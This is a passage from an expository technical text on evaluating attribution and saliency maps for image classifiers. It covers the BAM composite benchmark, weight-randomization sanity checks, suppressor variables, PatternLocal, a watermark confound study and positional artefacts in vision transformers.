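Method A does better than method B on contrast (0.30 against 0.04) but fails the other two measures. In the scene network, the dog raises the region's importance from 0.25 to 0.30 with method A, which is the wrong direction, and lowers it from 0.10 to 0.08 with method B. The harmless patch changes method A's value by 60% and method B's by 5%.

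### What the maps showed

Yang and Kim tested the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. They computed the contrast score over 10,000 images and each of the two rates over 100 images. With 100 images, chance can easily shift a rate by 5 points or more, so small differences in rank mean little.

Grad-CAM had a high contrast score and, in the graded series, followed the drop in accuracy more closely than any other map. The maps from the other methods changed much less. The guided backpropagation map hardly changed, and the edges of the dog remained visible whether or not the dog helped to identify the scene.

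Grad-CAM and the plain gradient had the highest input dependence rates, and so the fewest false positives. They also did best with the harmless patch. Most of the other methods wrongly marked the added dog as important in more than 80% of the images, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients multiply by pixel values, so a visible change to the image tends to show up in their maps even if it doesn't affect the output. Yang and Kim therefore question the common practice of multiplying a map by the image before displaying it.

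The objects' size may have helped Grad-CAM. If "a third to a half" refers to length, an object in a 224-pixel image is 75 to 112 pixels long. It then spans between two and four 32-pixel cells, which is enough for a coarse map to mark it. The 8-pixel shapes in other benchmarks would fit inside a single cell.

### Why the rankings differ

The plain gradient did well on both rates but had a low contrast score, like method B in the example. The contrast score depends on the size of a difference, whereas the input dependence rate depends only on its direction. Halving every value in a method's maps would halve its contrast score and leave both rates unchanged. Scaling each map to the range 0 to 1 reduces this problem, though outliers can still distort the comparison.

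Maps that contain no information about the network show what each measure can detect:

| Map | Model contrast | Input dependence | Input independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same positive value everywhere | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Fresh random values between 0 and 1 | about 0 | about 50% | nearly 100% |
| Edge filter | 0 | depends on the object and scene | usually low |

Random values pass the patch test because the measure averages over the whole region. The average of 5,000 random pixel values typically changes by only about 1% from one map to the next, well below the 10% threshold. Plain gradient maps are speckled, so some of the gradient's success on the patch test may also come from noise that averages out. Noise can't explain the gradient's high input dependence rate, though, because random maps score only 50% on that measure.

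Both rates can also penalise an accurate map. Suppose a scene network recognises bedrooms by the bed, and the pasted dog covers a blank wall. An accurate map may give the same low importance to the wall and the dog, but the input dependence rate counts this as a failure because the importance did not fall.

The patch test has a similar problem with evidence that cancels out. If a region contributes $+1$ to the score before the patch is added, the patch might make some of its pixels contribute $+3$ and others $-2$. The total is still $+1$, so the output stays the same. An accurate map would show both contributions, so the sum of its positive values would triple, and BAM would count this as a false positive.

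### A high contrast score that was unstable

BAM also applies its model contrast score to TCAV, a method that rates the importance of a concept, such as "dog", for a whole class instead of drawing a map. TCAV first finds the direction in one of the network's layers that best separates images with dogs from images without them. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which a small step in this direction would raise the class score. TCAV had a high contrast score and followed the graded series more closely than any other method tested.

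Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with their own networks in *Best of both worlds* and found that this success was fragile. An irrelevant direction should raise the class score for about half of the images and lower it for the rest, so TCAV should give it 0.5. The ideal contrast is therefore 0.5 (1 for the object network minus 0.5 for the scene network). In practice, the slope along an irrelevant direction is tiny but often has the same sign for nearly every image, so TCAV gives either 0 or 1. A score of 0 for the scene network makes the contrast 1, which is too high.

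Their version of the score subtracts the concept's highest value for any scene class. For dogs in the last layer of a ResNet-50, the median contrast was 1.00, but the 95% interval ran from 0 to 1 when they recomputed the concept direction from resampled images, so a single sample could have put TCAV at the top of the ranking by chance.

One method combines TCAV with Integrated Gradients and needs a baseline. Its contrast score for dogs was 0.75 with one baseline, 0.17 with a black image and 0.05 with a baseline that made the network as uncertain as possible. The layer, networks and concept were the same each time, so a larger contrast score does not necessarily mean a more faithful method.

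### Random weights and the choice of task

An older way to compare two networks on the same image is to replace one network's weights with random ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* randomized the layers of trained networks one after another, starting from the output. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps did not, and neither did those of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps. The results were the same for ImageNet photographs and for small pictures of digits and clothes. The paper recommended rejecting methods that fail the test. The test is still in use, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists several later variants.

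*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* objects that such a failure may come from the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should use the digit, and a random network may well respond to it too. If it does, similar maps for the two networks would both be right.

The objection has a formal version, in which the task influences both the trained network and the images used for testing. To isolate the effect of training on the map $A$, one averages over the tasks $t$ from which the image $x$ could have come:

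$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[A(x; f_t) - A(x; f_{\text{random}})\big]\, P(t \mid x)$$

Here $f_t$ is the network trained on task $t$. The original check used only ordinary tasks. If the average also includes a task for which the map does change, the method is not independent of the network.

The formal argument treats the task as a confounder, a common cause that can create a misleading association between the network and the map. This is questionable because the formula already holds the image fixed, which blocks the path from the task through the image to the map. The task still matters, though, because training on each task produces a different network, so a test of one does not cover the others.

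The experiments use tasks in which a trained network needs a different part of the image from the part that a random network responds to:

- In the first, a network learned to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. On ordinary, complete digits, the maps of guided backpropagation for this network clearly differed from those for a random network.
- The second added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy. This is the same design as BAM's, with two labels for one image.
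- The third joined two small photographs in random order. One came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The label was always the class of the photograph from the first group, so only one half of the image determined it.

In the second experiment, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient marked the object that determined the label. On the photograph pairs, the maps marked both halves when the network had random weights or had been trained only on ordinary ImageNet photographs. After further training on the pairs, the network reached about 77% accuracy, and both methods marked only the relevant half.

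These results contradict the idea that guided backpropagation always ignores the network. But they are example maps rather than scores, so they do not show how often the method succeeds. They also seem to conflict with BAM, where guided backpropagation hardly changed. One possible reason is that the irrelevant photograph in each pair is beside the relevant one, whereas BAM's dogs are in the middle of the relevant scene. Units that respond to scenery near a dog also receive the dog's outline, and guided backpropagation may carry that outline into the map.

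### Problems with randomizing weights

The objection also applies beyond digits. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that the usual test favours noisy maps. The test uses a similarity score that depends on covariance to compare the maps from before and after randomization. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so they get nearly the lowest possible similarity and pass easily.

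They also showed why a faithful map may have to stay partly the same. If only the upper layers are random, one can write the network as

$$f(x) = h(\phi(x))$$

where $\phi$ is the unchanged lower part and $h$ the randomized upper part. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of $h$ can make the output depend on it. A faithful map has to leave that pixel blank both before and after. In a ResNet, connections that skip layers also carry signals past the random weights, so even the class scores stayed correlated when Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer.

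The result can also depend on the type of data and the model. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) ran the randomization test on images and text. Binder and colleagues cite it as evidence that the same method can perform very differently when the model and task change.

Randomization is therefore most useful as a warning, since its result doesn't measure how good a map is. If the maps for the two networks are similar, we still have to check whether both networks rely on the same region. If the maps differ, the difference may reflect a real change in the network or just noise in the method.

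*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also includes a test closer to BAM. It keeps the images but shuffles their training labels, then trains a second network until the network has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of each digit for this network. But nobody knows which pixels a network uses to memorise arbitrary labels, and they may well include the digit. BAM's second set of labels refers to a known part of the image, so we can predict how the map should change. Clark and colleagues likewise compared networks trained with informative and uninformative watermarks.

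### From easy tests to real photographs

Composites are simpler than most photographs, so BAM's relevance to practice depends on the claim that methods that fail an easy test will also fail a harder one. This seems reasonable, and the results for guided backpropagation partly support it. The method responded weakly to the change of network in BAM and also failed the randomization test on ImageNet photographs.

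Other evidence goes against the claim. Binder and colleagues blurred regions of images and measured the effect on the network's output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation agreed with these effects much better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients did. In BAM, the plain gradient had done better than guided backpropagation on the patch test. Blurring has problems, as all deletion tests do, but the reversal shows that a method that does poorly on composites may still rank well on photographs.

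The claim also assumes a single scale from easy to hard, with composites always at the easy end. A pasted dog has a sharp outline, may be out of place in the scene and is often the most conspicuous thing in the picture. This makes the dog easy for a network to recognise, but when the dog is irrelevant, an edge-sensitive method may be more likely to highlight it than an ordinary object in a photograph. In Budding and colleagues' comparison of backgrounds, the more realistic one was harder for guided backpropagation but not for the plain gradient.

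The methods that did well on the simple rules in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* did poorly on the complex ones, so success on easy images does not guarantee success on harder ones.

A more direct test would train an object network and a scene network on real photographs that have both labels, with each object equally common in every scene. If the methods that fail on BAM also fail there, that would be good evidence for the claim. The hard part is removing an object from a photograph without leaving traces. BAM avoids this problem because it has the original scene.

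Until someone runs such a test, the cause of a failure on composites is a better guide than the failure itself to whether it will also occur on photographs. Multiplying by the pixel values will copy a visible but irrelevant object into the map in photographs as well as composites, so that fault should carry over. The same probably applies to guided backpropagation's tendency to keep edges, since *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* cites theoretical work in which the method partly reconstructs the input image. A low input dependence rate caused by pasting dogs over blank walls would be much weaker evidence about photographs.

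## Why maps mark regions that do not predict the label

A map can mark a region that carries no information about the label for two reasons, which can look the same on a heatmap. The network may use the region as a suppressor, to remove noise from the evidence elsewhere, in which case the map is accurate but easy to misread. Or the method may mark the region because it is bright or sharp-edged, regardless of how the network uses it.

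### A pixel that only cancels noise

Take an image with two pixels. The object pixel depends on the class $z$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and on the lighting $d$. The background pixel depends only on the lighting:

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad y = z$$

The lighting varies independently of the class, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model that uses only the sign of $x_1$ is right 84% of the time, because strong lighting sometimes hides the class. A model that uses only $x_2$ is right half the time, the same as guessing. But the difference is always right:

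$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z$$

The best linear model therefore has the weights $(1, -1)$. If the size of a weight measures importance, the background pixel is as important as the object, although it carries no information about the label. If the background pixel received only half the lighting, so that $x_2 = d/2$, its weight would have to be $-2$, twice the size of the object's.

Real noise is rarely shared so neatly. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out the case where both features contain Gaussian noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, and only the first depends on the class. The best weights then have the ratio

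$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noise in the two features is uncorrelated. In one of the paper's settings ($s_1^2 = 0.8$, $s_2^2 = 0.5$, $c = 0.8$), the ratio of the suppressor's weight to the weight of the feature that carries the class information is $-1.01$, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues proposed a correction in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). Instead of the weights, it shows how each feature varies together with the model's output. In the two-pixel example,

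$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1, f) = \mathrm{Cov}(z+d,\, z) = 1, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x_2, f) = \mathrm{Cov}(d, z) = 0$$

The background pixel drops out. For any linear model, multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features gives the corrected values, called the activation pattern:

$$a = \Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

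### Four answers for one image

Suppose the class is $+1$ and the lighting happens to be $-1$. The object pixel is then 0 and the background pixel is $-1$. Five methods give four different answers for this image:

| Method | Object pixel | Background pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zero | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values, interventional | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values, observational | 0.5 | 0.5 |
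| Covariance with the output | 1 | 0 |

Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, credit a feature with the average change in the expected output when its value becomes known. The interventional version fills in unknown features independently of the known ones. For a linear model, it gives each feature its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so here the background gets all the credit. The observational version fills in only values consistent with the known ones. Neither the object pixel's value of 0 nor the background pixel's value favours either class on its own, but together they determine the class, so each pixel gets half the credit.

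Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues found that LIME and the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation also give suppressors non-zero importance. The few methods that gave them exactly zero importance all used the correlations in the training data, whereas most attribution methods use only the model and the image. Deletion tests do not expose the problem, because replacing $x_2$ by its average lowers the model's accuracy from 100% to 84%, so a map scores better on the test if it marks the suppressor.

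Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested this on 8-by-8-pixel images in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021). The class determined the strength of a pattern in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor, independent of the class, appeared in the upper left and upper right. A linear classifier could therefore use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left, but nothing in the right half of the image predicted the class. They made 100 datasets of 1,000 images for each of five signal strengths.

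The classifiers were almost perfect at the highest signal strength, but the gradient, SHAP, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation still gave importance to the upper right corner in maps averaged over many images. Layer-wise relevance propagation gave it more importance than the lower left corner, where the signal was free of the distractor. The activation pattern and its extensions to neural networks, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, came close to a perfect score, but the test suited them because the correct region was the same in every image. Their maps for single images looked like their average maps and barely resembled the images.

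### Is it an error to mark a suppressor?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that marking regions that do not predict the label is an error for most purposes people have in mind. They want methods to have what they call the statistical association property, which means that a feature may get non-zero importance only if it is statistically related to the label.

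One of their examples is a disease that affects blood pressure but is equally common at all ages. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a good model subtracts the normal value for the patient's age. A doctor who sees that age was important may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of the disease. In hiring, a model with a non-zero weight on sex may be discriminating, or it may be removing the effect of sex from another feature. An importance score cannot distinguish these cases, and removing sex from the second model could make it less fair.

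The opposing view is that an attribution method should describe the model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) defend this view for some uses and reject it for others, though they discuss correlated features in general rather than suppressors. They defend it for loan decisions, because an applicant who is refused a loan wants to know what would change the bank's decision. In a test on real loan data, they set each applicant's top-ranked features to the average value, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the observational one.

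A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response is less interested in the particular model. Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients. The observational ranking found more of the 40, because it shares credit among correlated genes when the model uses only one of them. But it can also credit a feature the model never receives. In a mortality model, body mass index got credit although it was not an input, because it correlated with inputs such as waist size.

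*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* makes a similar distinction. A surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue needs to know where a signal originates, whereas a brain–computer interface for paralysed patients mainly has to read the signal accurately. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two kinds of Shapley value "a source of controversy".

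The two sides are mostly answering different questions. The suppressor belongs on a map of which pixels would change the output, but not on a map of where the evidence for the label is. Haufe and colleagues grant that most existing methods aim to find the features a model uses. Choosing observational Shapley values does not resolve the disagreement, since they gave the background pixel half the credit in the example above.

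It is not entirely clear whether the model uses $x_2$. Editing $x_2$ alone changes the output, but stronger lighting changes both pixels equally and leaves the output as it was. Because of the lighting case, Haufe and colleagues question whether such a model uses the suppressor at all. Attribution methods generally change one pixel without the other, which produces combinations that may never occur in a real photograph.

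A strict reading of the statistical association property would leave the map for an exclusive-or problem empty. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues add that a real suppressor is rarely completely independent of the label, which makes it unclear how much importance it should get.

The mask in a composite benchmark marks the pixels that carry evidence about the label. An attribution map is supposed to describe the model, so a map that marks a suppressor outside the mask is correct, even though the benchmark counts this as a false positive. The experimenter can check for suppression directly. In images with blended noise, one can brighten only the pixels around the object, and then brighten the object and its surroundings together. If the score changes in the first case but hardly at all in the second, the network is subtracting the surroundings, and a map with a halo around the object is accurate.

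### PatternLocal and the artificial lesions

PatternLocal, the 2025 method from Gjølbye and colleagues, extends the covariance correction to non-linear networks. It works in three steps:

1. It fits a linear model to the network's behaviour near one image, usually with LIME, which gives weights $w$.
2. It applies this linear model to the training images, giving each an output $\tilde y = w^\top x$.
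3. It measures how each feature varies with that output, counting training images more the closer they are to the image in question:

$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda}$$

The constant $\lambda$ keeps the result stable when there are few similar images. The method uses $\tilde y$ rather than the true label because using the label would explain the task instead of the network. It also assumes that a given pixel means roughly the same thing in different images, which is reasonable for aligned brain scans but not for most photographs.

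The clearest evidence that PatternLocal deals with suppression comes from the exclusive-or problem with tetrominoes. Gjølbye and colleagues kept the shapes equally strong and gradually replaced white noise with smoothed noise, in which neighbouring pixels can act as suppressors. The other methods got worse, while PatternLocal stayed about the same. But tuning against the masks favoured PatternLocal, because it had four settings to adjust and the plain gradient and guided backpropagation had none.

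The second test used the brain-scan benchmark that Marta Oliveira and six co-authors published in 2024, in which a network has to tell round artificial lesions from irregular ones. They took slices from scans of 1,007 healthy adults aged 22 to 37. To make the lesions, they smoothed random noise, kept the parts above a threshold, trimmed these blobs and sorted them by compactness. Gjølbye and colleagues used 7,500 slices of 128 by 128 pixels, split equally between training, validation and testing.

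They give this formula for adding lesions with mask $L$ to a scan $b$:

$$x = (1-L)\, b + 0.5\, L$$

A lesion pixel thus has the value 0.5 whatever tissue was there before, so the network has no tissue signal to subtract inside the lesion, except perhaps at a blurred edge. The scans are a more realistic test than tetrominoes in many ways, but they seem to offer little opportunity for the kind of suppression that PatternLocal is meant to correct.

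The table shows the results for a convolutional network with over 90% accuracy. The distance is the earth mover's distance as a fraction of the longest possible one, and the share is the fraction of importance outside the lesions, so lower is better for both. The last two columns include only importance above 0.9, where 1 is the maximum.

| Method | Distance, whole map | Share outside, whole map | Distance, above 0.9 | Share outside, above 0.9 |
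|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Plain gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.167 | 0.803 |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

The share outside the lesions measures false positives more directly than the distance does, and PatternLocal had a worse share than Integrated Gradients both with and without the threshold. The share for Integrated Gradients, 0.538, varied widely between scans, with a standard deviation of 0.43. With so few pixels left, a map tended to be either mostly right or mostly wrong.

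PatternLocal had difficulty partly because it scored whole regions of the scan rather than pixels, and a region that contains a lesion usually contains healthy tissue as well. LIME also scored regions, so it is the fairest comparison. PatternLocal was barely better than LIME on whole maps and clearly better above the threshold, where it marked an average of 2.5 regions per scan and LIME marked 4.5. These results support the claim that PatternLocal improves on LIME, but not that it consistently outperforms existing methods.

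### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Suppression cannot account for all false positives. On the smoothed noise in *XAI-TRIS*, an edge filter that does not use the network outperformed nearly every attribution method. Guided backpropagation kept the outlines of the dogs in BAM whether or not they mattered for the classification.

In a 2026 study of watermarks, Clark and colleagues tested how far such visual properties determine a map. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues had applied layer-wise relevance propagation to a classifier of horses and cars, and the map highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common in one class than the other, so the case became a prominent example of a map revealing a shortcut. Clark and colleagues asked whether the method would have highlighted the watermark even if it had not predicted the class.

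One experiment used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels, to make three datasets. In the confounded dataset, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. In the balanced one, half of each class had it, and in the third, no image did. The watermark was a pale logo with text at the top of the image, covering about 12% of the pixels. Each dataset was split at random five times, and five small convolutional networks were trained on each split.

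The networks did learn different things. The table shows the AUROC, which is the probability that a random dog gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat:

| Training images | Confounded test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks relied on the watermark, so a good attribution method should give the watermark much more importance in these networks than in the balanced ones.

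Clark and colleagues computed maps for every test photograph with and without the watermark, took absolute values and averaged over the colour channels. They then compared the average importance of the watermark's pixels $W$ with the average over all $D$ pixels:

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i}$$

A value of 1 means that the watermark area is no more important than the rest of the image. These are the averages for dogs:

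| Method | Confounded, with watermark | Balanced, with watermark | Never trained on watermarks, with watermark | Balanced, without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.01 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 | 1.04 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 | 1.04 |
| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 | 1.06 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 | 0.97 |
| Laplace edge filter | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.05 |

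Deconvolution is related to guided backpropagation and passes back only positive signals. Gradient SHAP estimates Shapley values from gradients. The last two methods are versions of layer-wise relevance propagation.

All five methods marked the watermark in all three kinds of network, and the values for the balanced networks were close to the edge filter's. A person could not have told from the heatmap whether the network relied on the watermark. The methods assigned the watermark the most importance in networks trained without watermarks, which suggests that novelty also contributes.

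### How much the training mattered

Across all three kinds of network, whether the test image contained the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the watermark's relative importance ($R^2$ of 0.45 to 0.67). Whether the training had been confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that salience drives the maps and that what the network learned has a negligible effect.

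The second half of that conclusion is too strong. The 3% figure compares only the confounded and balanced networks. Across all three kinds, the training explained between 8% and 31%. The percentages are also shares of the total variation, which includes the large difference between photographs with and without the watermark, so every other effect looks small. For dogs, adding the watermark raised the relative importance of its area by 0.93 with LRP-αβ in the confounded networks and by 0.65 in the balanced ones. With Integrated Gradients, the increases were 0.69 and 0.60. So the network's reliance on the watermark did affect the maps, but only someone who can compare the two networks can see the effect.

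The results were similar when the watermark appeared at random positions. The AUROC of the confounded networks again fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and the importance of the watermark again depended mainly on whether it was present in the test image. This matters because, with random positions, no particular place is informative when the watermark is absent. With a fixed position, the empty place is informative, so a faithful map for a confounded network might have marked it even in photographs without the watermark, but its relative importance there was only about 1.1.

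### Brightness or edges?

The watermark is bright and has many sharp edges. To separate the effects of brightness and edges, Clark and colleagues stored every brightness $v$ as $1 - v$, so that black became 1 and white became 0, and trained new networks. The pictures contain the same information, their edges are equally sharp, and the new networks were about as accurate as the old ones.

Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now assigned less importance to the watermarked area than to the same area in the plain photograph. Integrated Gradients did the same in the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still assigned more importance to the area when it contained the watermark.

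The arithmetic of the watermark makes this unsurprising. Clark and colleagues blended it in with

$$x' = 1 - g\,(1 - x)$$

where $g$ is between 0.2 and 0.4 on the logo. With $g = 0.2$, a pixel of 0.4 becomes 0.88. In the inverted encoding, the same pixel goes from 0.6 to 0.12. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero multiplies an average gradient by the pixel value, and the other two methods do something similar. If the gradients stayed the same, the pixel's importance would more than double in the first encoding and fall to a fifth in the second.

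For these three methods, "salience" is a slightly misleading name for the cause, because a pixel's numerical value matters more than how conspicuous the pixel is. Gradient times input can never mark a black ball for the same reason. For Deconvolution and LRP-αβ, edges and other visible structure are the more likely explanation.

The lightness experiment supports the same conclusion. Clark and colleagues took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles from COCO and described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. They adjusted every photograph to a standard distribution of lightness with an average of one half. In the confounded dataset, they darkened half of the animals to an average of one third and brightened half of the vehicles to two thirds. In the balanced dataset, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter.

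Networks trained on the confounded images relied heavily on lightness, as shown by the drop in their AUROC from 0.97 on similar images to 0.64 on balanced ones. For these networks, darkness indicated an animal as reliably as brightness indicated a vehicle, so a faithful method should have given the lightness channel extra importance in both dark and bright images. Four of the five methods gave it more importance in bright images and less in dark ones, even for networks trained without lightness changes. Only Deconvolution behaved as a good method should, giving the channel more importance in both kinds of image and only for the confounded networks, though it had been no better than the others on the watermarks.

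### What the watermark study leaves open

Taking absolute values hides one of the differences the study was designed to find. A network that uses the watermark as evidence for "dog" should have mostly positive values there, while one that subtracts the watermark to recover the fur beneath it should have a mixture of positive and negative values. Comparing signed maps might have distinguished the networks better.

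Clark and colleagues also ran the methods with their default settings, including a baseline of zero. They defend this choice because the defaults often follow the developers' recommendations, and because tuning a method against the correct region is usually impossible in real applications. The results are therefore a reason for caution about using the methods as supplied, but they don't prove that the methods would fail with a better baseline. The study used only one type of small network for each task and left out Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, which had produced the fewest false positives in BAM.

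Some of the importance given to the watermark may be correct. For the networks that had never seen one, watermarks in the test images lowered the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.87 or 0.85, so they affected the scores. The balanced networks are better evidence that the maps are wrong, because their AUROC hardly changed, but their scores could still have shifted without much change in the ranking of cats and dogs. These networks may also have used the watermark as a suppressor, since it is translucent and can cover part of the animal. The study controlled only the watermark, so it cannot show whether the animals received as much importance or more.

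In the April 2026 version of their paper, Haufe and colleagues cite the study as further evidence against current methods. Three of the four people who ran the study also co-wrote that paper, so the study is not independent support.

The paired photographs would allow a more decisive test. For each pair, one can measure how much the network's score changes when the watermark is added, then run Integrated Gradients with the plain photograph as the baseline instead of a black image. The importance then adds up to that change in score, by completeness, and every pixel outside the watermark gets zero. If the total is close to zero for the balanced networks and large for the confounded ones, the black baseline was at fault. If it is large for both, the balanced networks were also responding to the watermark.

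## Artefacts that vision transformers add to the map

Most of the benchmarks described so far tested convolutional networks, where a cell in a late layer roughly corresponds to the same position in the image. In a vision transformer, a late layer can store information about the object at background positions. A map computed from that layer may then mark pixels that had no effect on the answer.

### How a vision transformer mixes the image

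A vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied to image classification, cuts the picture into square patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224 by 224 pixel image gives 196 of them. A matrix $E$ turns the pixels $x_i$ of each patch into a list of numbers called a token. The network adds a learned position code $p_i$, because attention by itself ignores where the patches are. In every layer, attention then updates each token with a weighted sum over all the tokens. Leaving out some details, the two steps are

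$$t_i = E x_i + p_i, \qquad t_i' = t_i + \sum_j A_{ij} V t_j$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $V$ is a learned matrix. One extra token, the class token, has no patch. It collects information from the other tokens, and the classifier uses only this token after the last layer.

A unit in a convolutional network receives input from a small neighbourhood, which grows with each layer. Attention has no such limit, so the first layer of a vision transformer can already copy information about a bird in one corner into the token for a patch of sky in the opposite corner. Each token also keeps its old content, so it often still describes its patch. But the training loss depends only on the class token's prediction, so a patch's token in the final layer need not describe that patch.

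This affects methods that read a late layer, such as Grad-CAM and the attention map, which shows how much weight the class token gives to each patch. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion measure the effect of the input pixels, so they do not depend on where the network stores information.

### Patterns from the position codes

The position code travels through the network with the rest of the token and can leave the same pattern for every picture. In *Denoising Vision Transformers*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024) found such grid-like patterns in the output tokens of several networks, including DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million unlabelled images.

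Three observations suggest that the position codes cause the pattern. When Yang and colleagues gave DINOv2 an input of zeros, leaving only the position codes, a similar pattern appeared. A version of DINOv2 trained without position codes produced no such pattern. In a video, the pattern stayed in roughly the same place in the frame while the scene changed.

To remove the pattern, they cropped, resized and flipped each image many times. The image content moves with the crop but the pattern stays fixed to the frame, so the two can be separated. They then trained one extra transformer layer on 10,000 cleaned examples to remove the pattern in a single step. With this layer, an algorithm that locates objects from DINOv2's tokens succeeded on 58% of the images in one collection, up from 31%.

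In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) measured how much information a token contains about its position. They used white noise and microscope images of materials that look much the same everywhere, so the image content should not indicate position. They then used a linear model to predict each patch's coordinates from its token. An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect prediction, and values near or below 0 mean the token did not help.

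| Network | Training | $R^2$, microscope images | $R^2$, white noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (small) | no labels | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| DINOv3 (small) | no labels | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| SAM | segmentation | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| DeiT-B | ImageNet labels | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| CLIP-B | image captions | 0.12 | −0.06 |

Composite benchmarks usually use networks trained with class labels, in which this signal was weak. The maps may still contain patterns, because a linear model detects a gradual change across the image more easily than a fine repeating grid. Yang and colleagues saw patterns in CLIP and in DeiT-III, a later relative of DeiT.

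The extra layer from Yang and colleagues lowered DINOv2's $R^2$ only from 0.86 to 0.80. It weakened the horizontal signal but strengthened the vertical one. Pawlowsky and colleagues instead replaced the position codes with ALiBi, which reduces attention between patches according to their distance apart and adds nothing to the tokens. After further training, $R^2$ fell to −0.06, but the network became worse at representing a large object as a single whole.

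Both studies examined tokens, so it is unclear how much of the pattern appears in attribution maps. A simple check is to average the maps of many composite images in which the object is equally likely to be anywhere. The objects' contributions then even out, and any grid that remains comes from the network or the method.

### Relevance for the position codes

The position codes also help the network to recognise things, since a shape depends on which patches are next to each other. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that an attribution map should include the codes' contribution. Earlier versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for transformers traced relevance back to the content of each patch and dropped the position code's share, so they did not preserve the total relevance, which LRP is supposed to do.

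Their rule for position codes added at the input splits the relevance $R(t_i)$ in proportion to the two parts of the token:

$$R(p_i) = \frac{p_i}{E x_i + p_i}\, R(t_i)$$

The rule applies to each number in the token separately. If the content contributes 3, the position code contributes 1 and the relevance is 8, the content gets 6 and the position code gets 2. Some newer networks use rotary codes, which change the attention weights in every layer, so the method collects a separate share of relevance from each layer. The final map adds up the positive relevance of each patch's content and position. Because it leaves out negative values, it does not preserve the total relevance either.

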